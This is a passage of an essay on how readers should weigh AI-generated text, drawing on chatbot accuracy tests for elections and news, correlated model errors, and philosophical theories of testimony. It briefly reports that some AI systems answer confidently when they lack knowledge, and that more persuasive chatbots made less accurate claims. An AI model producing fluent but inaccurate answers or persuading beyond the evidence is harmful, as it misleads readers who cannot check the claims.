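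Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

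Other election tests produced higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An earlier study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). These results don't necessarily conflict, because an answer can be incomplete without containing a false statement, and a long answer has more chances to include an error than a short one. Forum AI also asked about elections in general, while the nonprofit's 13.9% concerns the practicalities of voting.

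Voting rules are hard to get right from memory. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, notes in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that the rules differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A model may have learned a deadline that was correct two years ago but has since changed.

For news, the main evidence is an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. This is the latest edition, and the EBU was still relying on it in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), but the systems it tested are now more than a year old, which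 is a long time in this field.

Much of the 45% comes from sourcing problems, such as claims with missing or misleading references, rather than factual errors. Sourcing problems were serious in 31% of answers. The EBU and BBC found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, but mostly because of poor sourcing. For judging whether a news summary is true, a figure nearer to 20% than 45% is a better starting point, with some allowance for improvements since 2025.

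### How often people get the same things wrong

A 14% error rate should lower a reader's trust only if she would otherwise expect fewer errors. Suppose that half of the voting advice she sees comes from AI systems and half from people, and that 14% of the AI advice is wrong. If 5% of the human advice is wrong, correct advice is about 0.65 times as likely as wrong advice to be AI-written (a likelihood ratio of 0.65), so learning that an AI system wrote it should lower her confidence. If 25% of the human advice is wrong, the ratio is about 1.5 and her confidence should rise. An official election website may well be closer to the first case, and a neighbour's recollection to the second.

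Comparable figures for people are mostly missing. The voting test, the broadcasters' audit and AA-Omniscience evaluated only AI systems. Nobody seems to have asked election staff the same questions about deadlines, or had the same journalists grade human-written answers without knowing who wrote them.

The closest human figure for news comes from a survey that the journalism researcher Scott Maier published in 2005. People who had been sources for stories in 14 American newspapers found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. This is higher than the audit's figure for AI assistants, but the two aren't fairly comparable because Maier's includes small mistakes and matters of emphasis, while the audit counted only major accuracy problems. Reporters also have to find out what happened, whereas an assistant usually summarises what reporters have already written. Maier's figure therefore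 shows little more than that the human error rate for news is well above zero.

Physics offers a better comparison, though an unplanned one. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems. When they checked with the experts who had contributed those problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions, and that the model's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but "several" is more than one, so the experts' first solutions contained more errors than the model's answers did. The experts may have been less careful with an unpublished exercise than with a paper. Still, someone who learns that GPT-6 Astra did a calculation of this type, rather than a specialist working alone, has no obvious reason to trust it less.

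People and models have also both taken GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. Artificial Analysis notes that experts with doctorates got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% even with web access. In November 2025, Google reported about 92% for its Gemini 3 Pro model. These exam questions each have one correct option, and they probably suit a model better than a request for advice would.

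Sometimes the alternative to asking a chatbot is using a search engine rather than asking a person. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. At least for claims like these, a reader might do better to trust a chatbot than to skim a page of search results.

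### Why "AI" is too coarse a category

Suppose a website publishes 100 paragraphs from AI system A, which is wrong 5% of the time, and 100 from system B, which is wrong 40% of the time. In total, 45 of the 200 paragraphs (22.5%) are wrong. If a reader knows only that a paragraph is AI-generated, her best estimate of the chance that it is wrong is 22.5%. But that is more than four times A's error rate and only a little over half of B's.

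This can lead her to check too many paragraphs or too few. If she checks any paragraph with more than a 10% chance of error, she will check all 200 and spend half her effort on system A's paragraphs, which contain only five errors. If she is busier and checks only those above 30%, she will check nothing and miss all 45 errors. If she knew which system wrote each paragraph, she would check only B's 100 paragraphs under either rule and find 40 of the 45 errors.

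The pooled error rate also depends on how much each system writes. If A wrote 180 of the paragraphs and B wrote 20, the rate would be 8.5%, even though neither system had changed. A reader who learned last year how reliable "AI content" was could be badly wrong this year just because people had switched products.

Rates in the voting test also varied by product. The overall rate of 13.9% is less than half of Claude's and somewhat above ChatGPT's. If the seven products gave equal numbers of answers, the four not listed above must have averaged about 7%.

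The name of the model is a limited guide to accuracy, because the same model can be excellent at one task and unreliable at another. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, had a hallucination rate of 51% in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported this as a large improvement on 92% for OpenAI's previous model, so an opinion based on the older model would have been quickly out of date. The rate can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. Language also made a difference in the voting test, where 32% of the Spanish answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

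"Written by a human" is at least as coarse a label, since it covers both pharmacists and people who sell fake medicines. But readers usually know more than that, often the writer's name, profession or publication, and have some experience of how reliable such sources are. An "AI-generated" label alone omits the equivalent details, which are the model, its version and its task.

### Who prompted, checked and posted it

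All of these tests measured what AI systems produce when researchers ask them questions. The AI content that readers find on the web is only what somebody chose to publish, and its error rate can be very different.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 paragraphs about paracetamol doses, and 100 of them contain an error. A pharmacist reads them all for a clinic's website, removes 80 of the faulty ones, and publishes the other 920, of which 20, or about 2%, are wrong. The owner of an advertising site publishes all 1,000 without reading them, so 10% are wrong. A third person, who wants to spread dangerous advice, posts only paragraphs that give too high a dose limit, so all of them are wrong. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate on all three sets.

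Whether checking works depends on who does it and on the type of error. Some mistakes by the weaker systems in *TheoPhysEval* would have been obvious to an expert. For one four-dimensional problem, for example, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. A physicist who knew the paper would probably have caught this before posting the answer, but an enthusiastic amateur might have posted it with the working attached. Chandra and colleagues think that even the weakest systems would do substantially better if a researcher could review their output and ask for corrections, as in normal use. A test without such help may therefore underestimate the quality of what competent people publish with AI systems and overestimate the quality of what careless people publish.

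The person who writes the prompt also influences the answer. Innovating for the Public Good found that when a question repeated a political attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of the sources cited to 4%, while the shares of local news and partisan outlets rose. Someone who wants a hostile article can get different material from the same chatbot by asking a hostile question, and readers of the article don't see the question.

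The poster's motive matters too, as it does with fake videos. An anonymous paragraph about a candidate's criminal record, posted the night before an election, deserves much more suspicion than one on descaling a kettle, even if the same model wrote both.

Some of a reader's ordinary habits, such as checking who published something, are more useful than a table of error rates. If a hospital publishes a leaflet and says that a chatbot drafted it, the hospital's checking procedures are probably a better guide to the leaflet's accuracy than the chatbot's average performance. If the reader doesn't know who posted something, she can't assume that anyone read it first.

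### Quality cues when polish is cheap

Employers have long treated a carefully tailored cover letter as a good sign, because it takes time and people who understand the job can write a good one more easily than people who don't. Economists call this a costly signal, which is an action that reveals a quality in someone because people without that quality would find the action harder or less worthwhile.

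Galdin and Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs. They measured how closely each application matched the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with well-tailored applications before language models became widely available, but not afterwards.

The two economists then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and the study concerns workers' ability rather than the truth of what they write. But the same loss of information affects anyone who treats careful prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

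The change also hurts capable applicants who still write their own letters, because an employer usually can't tell their letters from the rest. If she could, tailoring would again be a useful sign of ability among the letters people wrote themselves.

Good presentation might be a bad sign in AI-generated text. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking chatbot answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. In the last section's invented example, polish in AI prose was almost no evidence either way, but this finding would make it evidence of error. One possible explanation is that impressive answers tend to be longer and more detailed, so they have more chances to include a mistake even if each sentence is as reliable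 as in a plainer answer. Since the finding comes from a single study of four chatbots, it is probably safer to ignore polish than to count it against a text.

People also rely on whether an argument persuades them. If it still seems convincing after they have considered their objections, they normally take this as some evidence that its conclusion is true. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

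This doesn't mean that the systems misled anyone. Good teachers are persuasive too, and people can donate to a charity without believing anything false. But a sufficiently skilled persuader can convince people of false claims almost as easily as true ones, so feeling convinced is then weak evidence that a claim is true. In an earlier study by the same lead author, a large experiment on political persuasion published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their factual statements less accurate.

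This matters most when readers can't check the argument themselves. If an AI system persuades them of something on a subject they know little about, they have less reason to trust their new opinion than if an ordinary acquaintance had persuaded them, because the acquaintance would have found it harder to make a bad argument sound good.

### Ten texts that agree

One of the methods on Magnus's list is to believe what several sources repeat. This works because sources that make mistakes independently seldom make the same one, but AI systems' mistakes are often not independent.

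Suppose a source is right 80% of the time about whether a claim is true, and the reader starts out undecided. If one such source supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the reader should be 80% confident. If ten independent sources support it, she multiplies ten fours for a ratio of more than a million. But if all ten are copies of one chatbot answer, the ratio is still 4 because the other nine add no evidence.

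Even a small chance of copying removes most of the benefit of having ten texts. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that all ten come from a single answer, and a nine in ten chance that they are independent. If all ten agree, the ratio is then about 9, which gives her 90% confidence. It would be about a million if the texts were certain to be independent. Ten independent sources would almost never all support a false claim, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a shared mistake. If the chance of copying is one in two, the ratio is about 4.5, and ten texts give her 82% confidence, barely above the 80% she would get from one.

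Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to share more mistakes. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A reader who consults only the best models may therefore get fewer wrong answers, but those wrong answers may be more alike.

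On one physics test problem about black holes, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek, which come from three different developers, all made the same mistake when they had no web access. They calculated the lengths of certain curves when the problem required the areas of surfaces. Someone who asked all three and took a vote could have ended up confident in a wrong answer.

AI models probably share mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text, so a common misconception on the web can end up in all of them. Chatbots that search the web may also find the same outdated page, and as people publish more AI-generated text, one model's mistake can become another's source. Human sources can share mistakes too, as when fifty newspapers print one news agency's faulty story, but readers can often see the agency's name at the top. They have no such sign that ten AI-generated articles share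 an origin when the articles appear on different websites under invented bylines.

Disagreement between AI systems is still informative. If one chatbot gives the voter registration deadline as 5 October and another gives 19 October, at least one of them is wrong, and the voter knows she needs to check. If both give 19 October, she should be somewhat more confident, but she would learn far more from the election office's website. The officials who publish the deadline there also set or administer it, so they are unlikely to have made a mistake that two chatbots might share.

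## Theories of testimony and what a label changes

A voter who believes the registration deadline on an election office's website has probably never checked whether the office usually gets its dates right. Most people would still call her belief justified. Philosophers disagree about what justifies it, and their theories have different implications for a reader who learns that a text is AI-generated.

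*Reductionists* think a hearer needs independent, positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable. This view goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century, and Elizabeth Fricker is a prominent recent defender. *Anti-reductionists* (also called non-reductionists) think a hearer may believe what someone says unless she has a reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held this view, as have C.A.J. Coady and Tyler Burge more recently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two views appear as conditions on justified belief, roughly as follows:

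- Reductionism: a hearer's belief in what a speaker says is justified if and only if (a) she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, which don't ultimately rest on testimony themselves, and (b) she has no undefeated defeater.
- Anti-reductionism: condition (b) is enough.

A defeater is undefeated if nothing else she knows cancels it. Reductionism is named for condition (a), which reduces learning from other people to hearing or reading what they say, remembering how such statements turned out before, and drawing an inference.

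Both conditions are about the hearer, so *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) treats this dispute as separate from the question of whether an AI system can assert anything. That question matters more to philosophers who think that a speaker gives hearers a reason to believe by taking responsibility for what they say. Either way, a reader has to decide whether to believe the text.

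### A record built on human speakers

Global reductionists think a hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. The paracetamol reader would reason that somebody wrote that eight tablets is the daily limit, that what people write is mostly true, and that eight is therefore probably the limit. Her evidence for the middle step is a lifetime of comparing what people told her with what she later found out.

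Once she learns that an AI system wrote the paragraph, the middle step no longer applies, because it was about people. She could replace it with "what AI systems write is mostly true", which may well be correct, but she would need separate evidence for that. People are often reliable because they saw what they describe or because they would be embarrassed to get it wrong, and she can't assume that either reason applies to a machine.

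She might reply that she has been reading AI-generated text for years without knowing it, so her record already covers it. Suppose she has checked 200 written claims and found 186 of them true, or 93%. Unknown to her, people wrote 140 of the claims, of which 136 were true (97%), and AI systems wrote the other 60, of which 50 were true (83%). Her 93% is a fair estimate for the next unlabelled claim if the mixture stays the same, but it is too high for a claim labelled as AI-generated. She can't work out the right figure because she never knew which claims AI systems wrote.

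If she tries to build a new record for AI systems, she faces an old objection of Coady's. To find out whether Alice tells the truth, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and to find out about Bill she may have to ask Carly, so she either ends up back at Alice or never stops asking. A reader who checks one chatbot's answers by asking another has the same problem, and it is worse if the two share mistakes. Published error rates don't entirely solve it, because a test result is also testimony. Under condition (a), she may rely on that result only if she has reasons to trust the testers that don't come from testimony, such as having checked some of their answers herself.

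Fricker objects that testimony is too varied to have one general level of reliability. Most people are reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. AI-generated content is at least as varied, so even a sound general record for it would be a poor guide to the reliability of one paragraph about paracetamol.

### The record of this source

Local reductionists, including Fricker, hold that people are justified in believing a speaker only if they have reasons to think that speaker is reliable on that occasion. On this view, an AI label changes which track record applies, and it can either give readers justification for believing the content or remove it.

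Suppose the reader finds the paragraph in an anonymous forum post. She knows nothing about the poster, so she has no positive reasons and isn't justified in believing it. She then learns that the post is the unedited answer of a particular chatbot, whose dosing advice she has compared with leaflets 100 times and found right 95 times. The label gives her the positive reasons she lacked. If she had instead found the paragraph on the blog of a pharmacist who had been right 99 times out of 100, the same label would have lowered her confidence a little but left her belief justified. A bare "AI-generated" notice on the pharmacist's blog could weaken her justification more. Unless she has reason to think the pharmacist checked the text, she can no longer rely on the pharmacist's record, and the notice gives her no other record to rely on.

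A track record has to be for the same system and version, since accuracy varies with both, and even then it may not extend to a neighbouring topic. In 2023, ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, but it attributed the closely related "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did, but a reader can't assume the same of a chatbot. Current systems are far more accurate, but 100 correct answers about adult doses are still weaker evidence of accuracy about infant doses than about adult ones.

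Critics say that local reductionism demands too much. A traveller abroad who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she doesn't know the stranger's track record. The philosopher Tim Kenyon replies that the context can give her reasons to believe the stranger. A reader of AI-generated text can also use context, such as the fact that a hospital published it.

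Another criticism is that people are bad at noticing when a particular statement is false. AI-generated text makes this harder. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users should match their trust to how trustworthy a system is, but that fluent conversation and hidden workings make this difficult. In March 2023, one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1802. Someone who didn't know the period would have had little reason to suspect the answer. A local reductionist can accept this criticism and conclude that readers should rely on records instead of on how an answer sounds.

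### What kind of doubt a label raises

Reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that a person is no longer justified in believing a claim if they have an undefeated defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that other evidence does not overcome. Both therefore need to know whether an AI label is such a reason. That depends on whether the label is evidence that the claim is false or only evidence that the source is unreliable.

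Suppose a reader has no idea whether two medicines are safe to take together, and puts the chance at 50%. A source that is right 90% of the time on such questions says they are safe, so she moves to 90%. What she should do next depends on what she learns about the source:

| What she learns | Her confidence that the medicines are safe |
|---|---|
| The source is right 75% of the time | 75% |
| The source answers at random | 50% |
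| The source is wrong 80% of the time | 20% |

A source that answers at random provides no evidence, so learning that the source is random is a complete undercutting defeater, and the reader should return to the confidence she had before reading the text. She has evidence that the medicines are unsafe together only in the last row, because an answer from a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite. An "AI-generated" label would rarely give her such evidence, since hardly any AI system is wrong more often than chance on a yes-or-no question. It could if the person who posted the text had deliberately chosen false answers, but then her evidence would be about the poster's motives. A label that lowers trust is usually a partial undercutting defeater, as in the first row, and she should still be more confident than she was before reading the text.

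An AI label is itself testimony, since somebody is telling the reader where the text came from. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, gives an example in which Professor X tells her a theorem he has just proved. Professor Y then tells her that X is highly unreliable, which gives her an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop relying on X's word. Later she catches Y spreading lies to discredit X, and this cancels the defeater. Similarly, a reader can recover her original trust in a text if she finds that a newspaper's rival attached the AI label or that a poor detector produced it.

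A label can weaken a reader's justification for believing a text even if she ignores it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey counts as defeaters the doubts that a person *ought* to have, given the evidence available to her, whether or not she has them. A reader who sees the label, knows that the system often gets doses wrong and believes the paragraph anyway still has a defeater. It is less clear whether a notice in tiny grey type counts as available to someone who never saw it.

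### Burge and the rational source

Anti-reductionists hold that a reader has a presumptive right to trust a text without positive reasons, but this right may not cover AI-generated text. Reid traced it to natural human tendencies to tell the truth and to believe others, along with some sense of when to be suspicious. His account therefore gives a reader no presumptive right to trust a machine. Burge's version is more likely to cover AI-generated text because it isn't limited to human beings.

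Burge's "Acceptance Principle" is that people are entitled to accept an intelligible claim presented as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out the argument behind it:

1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because expressing a thought takes something that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because its perception, memory and reasoning normally produce true beliefs, and it wouldn't make claims about matters outside its competence.
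3. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth.

Each sign can sometimes mislead. The argument would apply equally to a human or, in Graham's words, "a Martian or an intelligent blob".

Lying is a difficulty for the Acceptance Principle, because a perfectly rational person may have good reason to lie. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth whatever the speaker's interests. On his view, a liar falls short of full rationality, and hearers may presume that speakers aren't falling short in this way unless they have special grounds for suspicion. Graham accepts the principle but doubts this defence, because something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system, for example, exists to detect danger, and it may keep the rabbit alive even if most of its alarms are false. If the principle instead holds because of contingent facts about human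 social life, a reader would need separate evidence before extending it to machines.

The link that Burge relies on, between intelligibility and truth, requires somebody's reasoning to be behind the particular combination of words. For fluent AI-generated text, it is therefore not enough that the people who wrote the model's training text were rational sources. A program that joined sentences from medicine leaflets at random could attach the adult limit of eight tablets to a paragraph about toddlers, even though careful people wrote every sentence. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that language models inherit the products of human testimony without inheriting a speaker's standing. It predicts that models preserve the general patterns of a practice better than details such as sources and defeaters. The missing caution about low body weight is the kind of detail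 that could be lost this way.

The AI system itself might be the rational source. Magnus argues that it is not, because a chatbot has only a model of discourse, with no beliefs and no concern for truth. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that these systems substitute plausibility for justification. Both descriptions fit the best current systems less well than they fitted earlier ones. When GPT-6 Astra solved the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, it did what people would call reasoning if a human had done it. Whether it also has beliefs and intentions, as Burge's first step requires, is unsettled.

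Burge's second step seems weaker than his first when applied to AI. His rational source stays silent about what it doesn't know, but the AA-Omniscience results showed that some of the best language models often answer anyway. So a system could be rational enough to pass the first step and still write fluent sentences that are a poor sign of truth when it lacks the answer.

A reader who doesn't know that a text is AI-generated is in a different position. For Burge, a capacity gives entitlement if it is reliable in normal conditions, much as people judge a heart by how it works in a body and not on a shelf. Graham takes the normal conditions for understanding speech to be those in which the capacity evolved and in which the person learned the language. For most adults alive today, those were conditions in which practically every fluent speaker was a human being. When conditions change without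 a person's noticing, the entitlement survives, provided she has no reason to think they have changed. The reader of an unlabelled AI-generated text can therefore be entitled to believe it even if the system is unreliable, and a label can end that entitlement by giving her such a reason. (A child who learns to talk partly by talking to chatbots might have different normal conditions. Burge says little about how to draw the line.)

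### Computer proof

Burge also wrote about believing a machine, in a 1998 paper. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) applies that paper to language models. Burge's example was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. No human could go through the whole calculation.

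Some philosophers concluded that belief in the theorem rested on an experiment, with the reliability of computers as one of its premises. Burge disagreed. He argued that relying on the program was like relying on memory in the middle of a long proof, because the program carried out steps that Appel and Haken would otherwise have carried out themselves. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma uses it without first testing her memory. Burge thought mathematicians were likewise entitled to accept the print-out unless they had reason to think the computer had malfunctioned.

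He contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. People could come to trust the genius, but only because of a good track record. Duede and Davey think language models resemble the genius, because nobody can give an intelligible account of the steps that turn the input into the output. They imagine a neural network that has sorted every test graph correctly and then marks all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases as passing. Mathematicians would have strong inductive evidence for the theorem, but not the kind of entitlement that Appel and Haken had. If the system writes out its proof, a transparent proof checker can restore that entitlement, because the mathematicians then rely on the checker.

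This shows that Burge would extend entitlement to machines, but only if they carry out reasoning their users understand. A chatbot that writes a paragraph about paracetamol doesn't meet that condition. The comparison with the genius is limited, though, because Duede and Davey are concerned with knowledge that rests on reason alone, which the paracetamol reader doesn't need. According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge later decided that nobody gets such knowledge from testimony. He kept the Acceptance Principle, however, and since the genius is a person, the principle presumably still covers what the genius says. Opacity alone therefore can't disqualify a language model. The problem is that the reader has no transparent procedure to rely on and also can't tell whether the source is rational.

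### The aliens' notebook

Lackey's best-known case against anti-reductionism relies on this sort of doubt. Perrine quotes it in full in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*. Sam sees an alien in a forest drop what appears to be a diary in English. He reads on its first page that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. Sam knows nothing about these aliens, and he has no evidence that the report is false or the diary unreliable. Anti-reductionism therefore seems to allow him to believe the report, but Lackey thinks that believing it would be plainly irrational. The aliens might routinely deceive strangers, their language might look like English but use "not" to affirm things, or the apparent diary might be what they read as science fiction.

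Not all of these possibilities apply to a labelled AI text. The language really is English, because the model learned it from people. But the text could be fiction, since a reader who sees only the output can't tell whether the prompt asked for a story or for advice. It could also be deceptive, if the person who wrote the prompt wanted to mislead.

The notebook case is a form of the gullibility objection, that anti-reductionism would let people believe any anonymous blogger they had no reason to doubt. Some anti-reductionists reply that a hearer must also be on the lookout for defeaters. Perrine replies that Sam already has one. Like any adult, Sam knows many ways in which testimony goes wrong, and he knows that he has never dealt with an alien before. He should therefore doubt the notebook, even without evidence against this particular alien. Perrine thinks that if Sam had found the notebook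 without seeing who dropped it, and had reasonably assumed that a human traveller wrote it, he would know that tigers had eaten some of the writer's companions.

The two versions of the story closely match labelled and unlabelled AI text. On Perrine's account, a label defeats the presumption because it reveals an unfamiliar kind of source to someone who knows how testimony can fail. That description fit most readers in 2022. A reader who has used chatbots every day since then is no longer in Sam's position, and her doubts should depend on what she has found chatbots to be good and bad at. Readers also now know that an unlabelled text may be AI-generated, so they have less excuse than Sam for assuming a human author.

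Reductionists have their own awkward case in small children. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check whether her parents usually tell the truth, so by condition (a) she isn't justified in believing them when they say the oven is hot. Fricker answers with a hybrid view. Adults need positive reasons to believe what people tell them, but children who are still learning about the world may believe it unless they have reason not to. If that exemption extends to talking machines, a label doesn't help the child, who can't understand it, so her parents have to choose which machines she listens to.

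Lackey also defends a hybrid view, but hers sets requirements for both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs enough positive reasons to make relying on the speaker not irrational, though these can be much weaker than reductionists require. She has cited studies suggesting that even young children can appreciate such reasons. The speaker must be reliable. A label can affect only whether the hearer's requirement is met. Someone who believes what a bad system has written on a respectable-looking website may have done nothing wrong and still lack justification, because the source is unreliable, and adding or removing a label wouldn't change that.

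### Three cases

Suppose an adult reader finds the paracetamol paragraph with no named author and no sign of who checked it. It might have no label, an accurate "AI-generated" label that doesn't name the system, or one that names a system whose dosing advice she has often compared with leaflets and found reliable.

The theories disagree most about the unlabelled text. They disagree much less when the reader knows the system's record, because even an anti-reductionist who thinks the label defeats the presumption of trust can accept that a good record restores it. DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances but not as a credible ordinary testifier. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about whether to believe AI systems' reports of their own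 inner states, warns against relying on AI testimony in one area and dismissing it in another without a principled reason. A difference in track record would be such a reason, but the mere fact that the source is an AI system would not.

The verdicts below are about whether she is justified in believing the paragraph, not how confident she should be or whether she should also read the leaflet.

| | No label | Label, unknown system | Label, system with a good known record |
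|---|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Justified, if her experience supports trusting written claims in general | Not justified, because her record is of people | Justified, but only by reasons specific to this system |
| Local reductionism | Not justified, unless the context supplies reasons | Not justified, unless the context supplies reasons | Justified, if the record covers this subject and version |
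| Anti-reductionism (Burge) | Justified, unless something suggests that the source is unreliable or not a person | Probably not justified, because she has reason to doubt that a rational source is behind the claim | Justified, because the record answers the doubt |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Justified, if she has some reason to trust it and the source is in fact reliable | Usually not justified, because she has too little reason to trust it | Justified, if the system is still reliable |

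## Who stands behind AI-generated text

Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that eight tablets is the daily limit for paracetamol, and the customer's husband later asks how she knows. She can answer that the pharmacist told her, and refer any further doubts to the pharmacist. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* presents this "passing the buck" as a main argument for the *assurance view*, which holds that speakers give hearers a reason to believe what they say by taking responsibility for its truth. If the pharmacist's words were only evidence, like a footprint, the customer would have to defend her own reading of them.

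Someone who got the same sentence from a chatbot has no obvious person to pass responsibility for it to. How much that matters depends on what the pharmacist's responsibility added to the reasons for trusting what she said.

### What a speaker takes on

*Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) argues that a speaker makes her words a reason for belief by openly taking responsibility for their truth. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the speaker gives the hearer a right to complain if she is wrong or can't produce reasons. Someone who sees a friend obviously going to the fridge for another beer has evidence that there is beer in it. If the friend says there is beer in the fridge, he also takes responsibility for the claim.

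Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, treats telling as an invitation. A speaker tells a hearer something when he recognises that she intends to give him a reason to believe it, and intends him to get that reason simply by recognising her intention. If he needs the time and she tells him it is noon, he slights her if he thinks her word gives him no reason at all to believe it. He doesn't slight her if he only doubts her watch, or if he overheard her telling somebody else.

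Hinchman thinks people who overhear a claim get only ordinary evidence from it. Moran thinks they get the same reason to believe it as the person addressed. The review explains Moran's view by comparing the right to complain with a speed limit. Only the police can enforce the limit, but it gives every driver a reason to expect that others will roughly keep to it. The dispute matters less for published text, because Hinchman counts a journal's readers among the people a writer can tell something, and a web page presumably addresses whoever opens it.

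### Whether responsibility makes a claim more likely to be true

Critics object that guaranteeing a claim doesn't make it true, since people can give guarantees dishonestly or carelessly. Nickel's example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist. His colleagues believed what he told them about his studies until 2011, when an investigation found that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Lackey's case, in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn eavesdrops. Only you received an assurance, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about your friend, your belief seems no better justified than hers.

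Kallestrup (2019), in *The Epistemology of Testimonal Trust*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If assurances from unreliable speakers give reasons for belief, trust seems to create those reasons out of nothing. If only reliable speakers' assurances do, the reasons seem to come from reliability alone. Kallestrup answers that assurance makes a belief reasonable, while reliability makes it probable. On this view, Stapel's colleagues had reasonable beliefs that were not likely to be true. That may be fair to the colleagues, but a parent looking for a safe dose needs an answer that is likely to be true.

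Hinchman accepts that trust justifies a belief only if the speaker is in fact trustworthy on the subject and there is no contrary evidence that the hearer ought to have. He compares this with memory. If a man's memory is reliable, he is justified in believing that he ate cereal this morning because he remembers it, without first gathering evidence that his memory is reliable.

Nickel also sets out another reply, which seems stronger. People who know that others can hold them to account tend to take more care, so responsibility makes them more reliable. Suppose people got 10% of dosing claims wrong when they posted anonymously and 4% when they signed their names. A signature would then be a good reason to trust a claim more. This reply explains why readers care who stands behind a text, but it turns assurance into a kind of evidence, which Moran and Hinchman wanted to avoid, and Evelyn can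 use that evidence as well as you can. Responsibility is also only one way to become reliable. An AI system that nobody answers for could still be right 99% of the time, and a reader who knew this would have an excellent reason to believe it.

### Testimony, instrument or neither

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to deny that chatbots can testify. The assumptions are that a testifier must intend to testify, that others must be able to judge the testifier as a rational and responsible agent, and that they must be able to trust the testifier. Trusting involves more than relying on something, as when people rely on a bridge but trust its builders.

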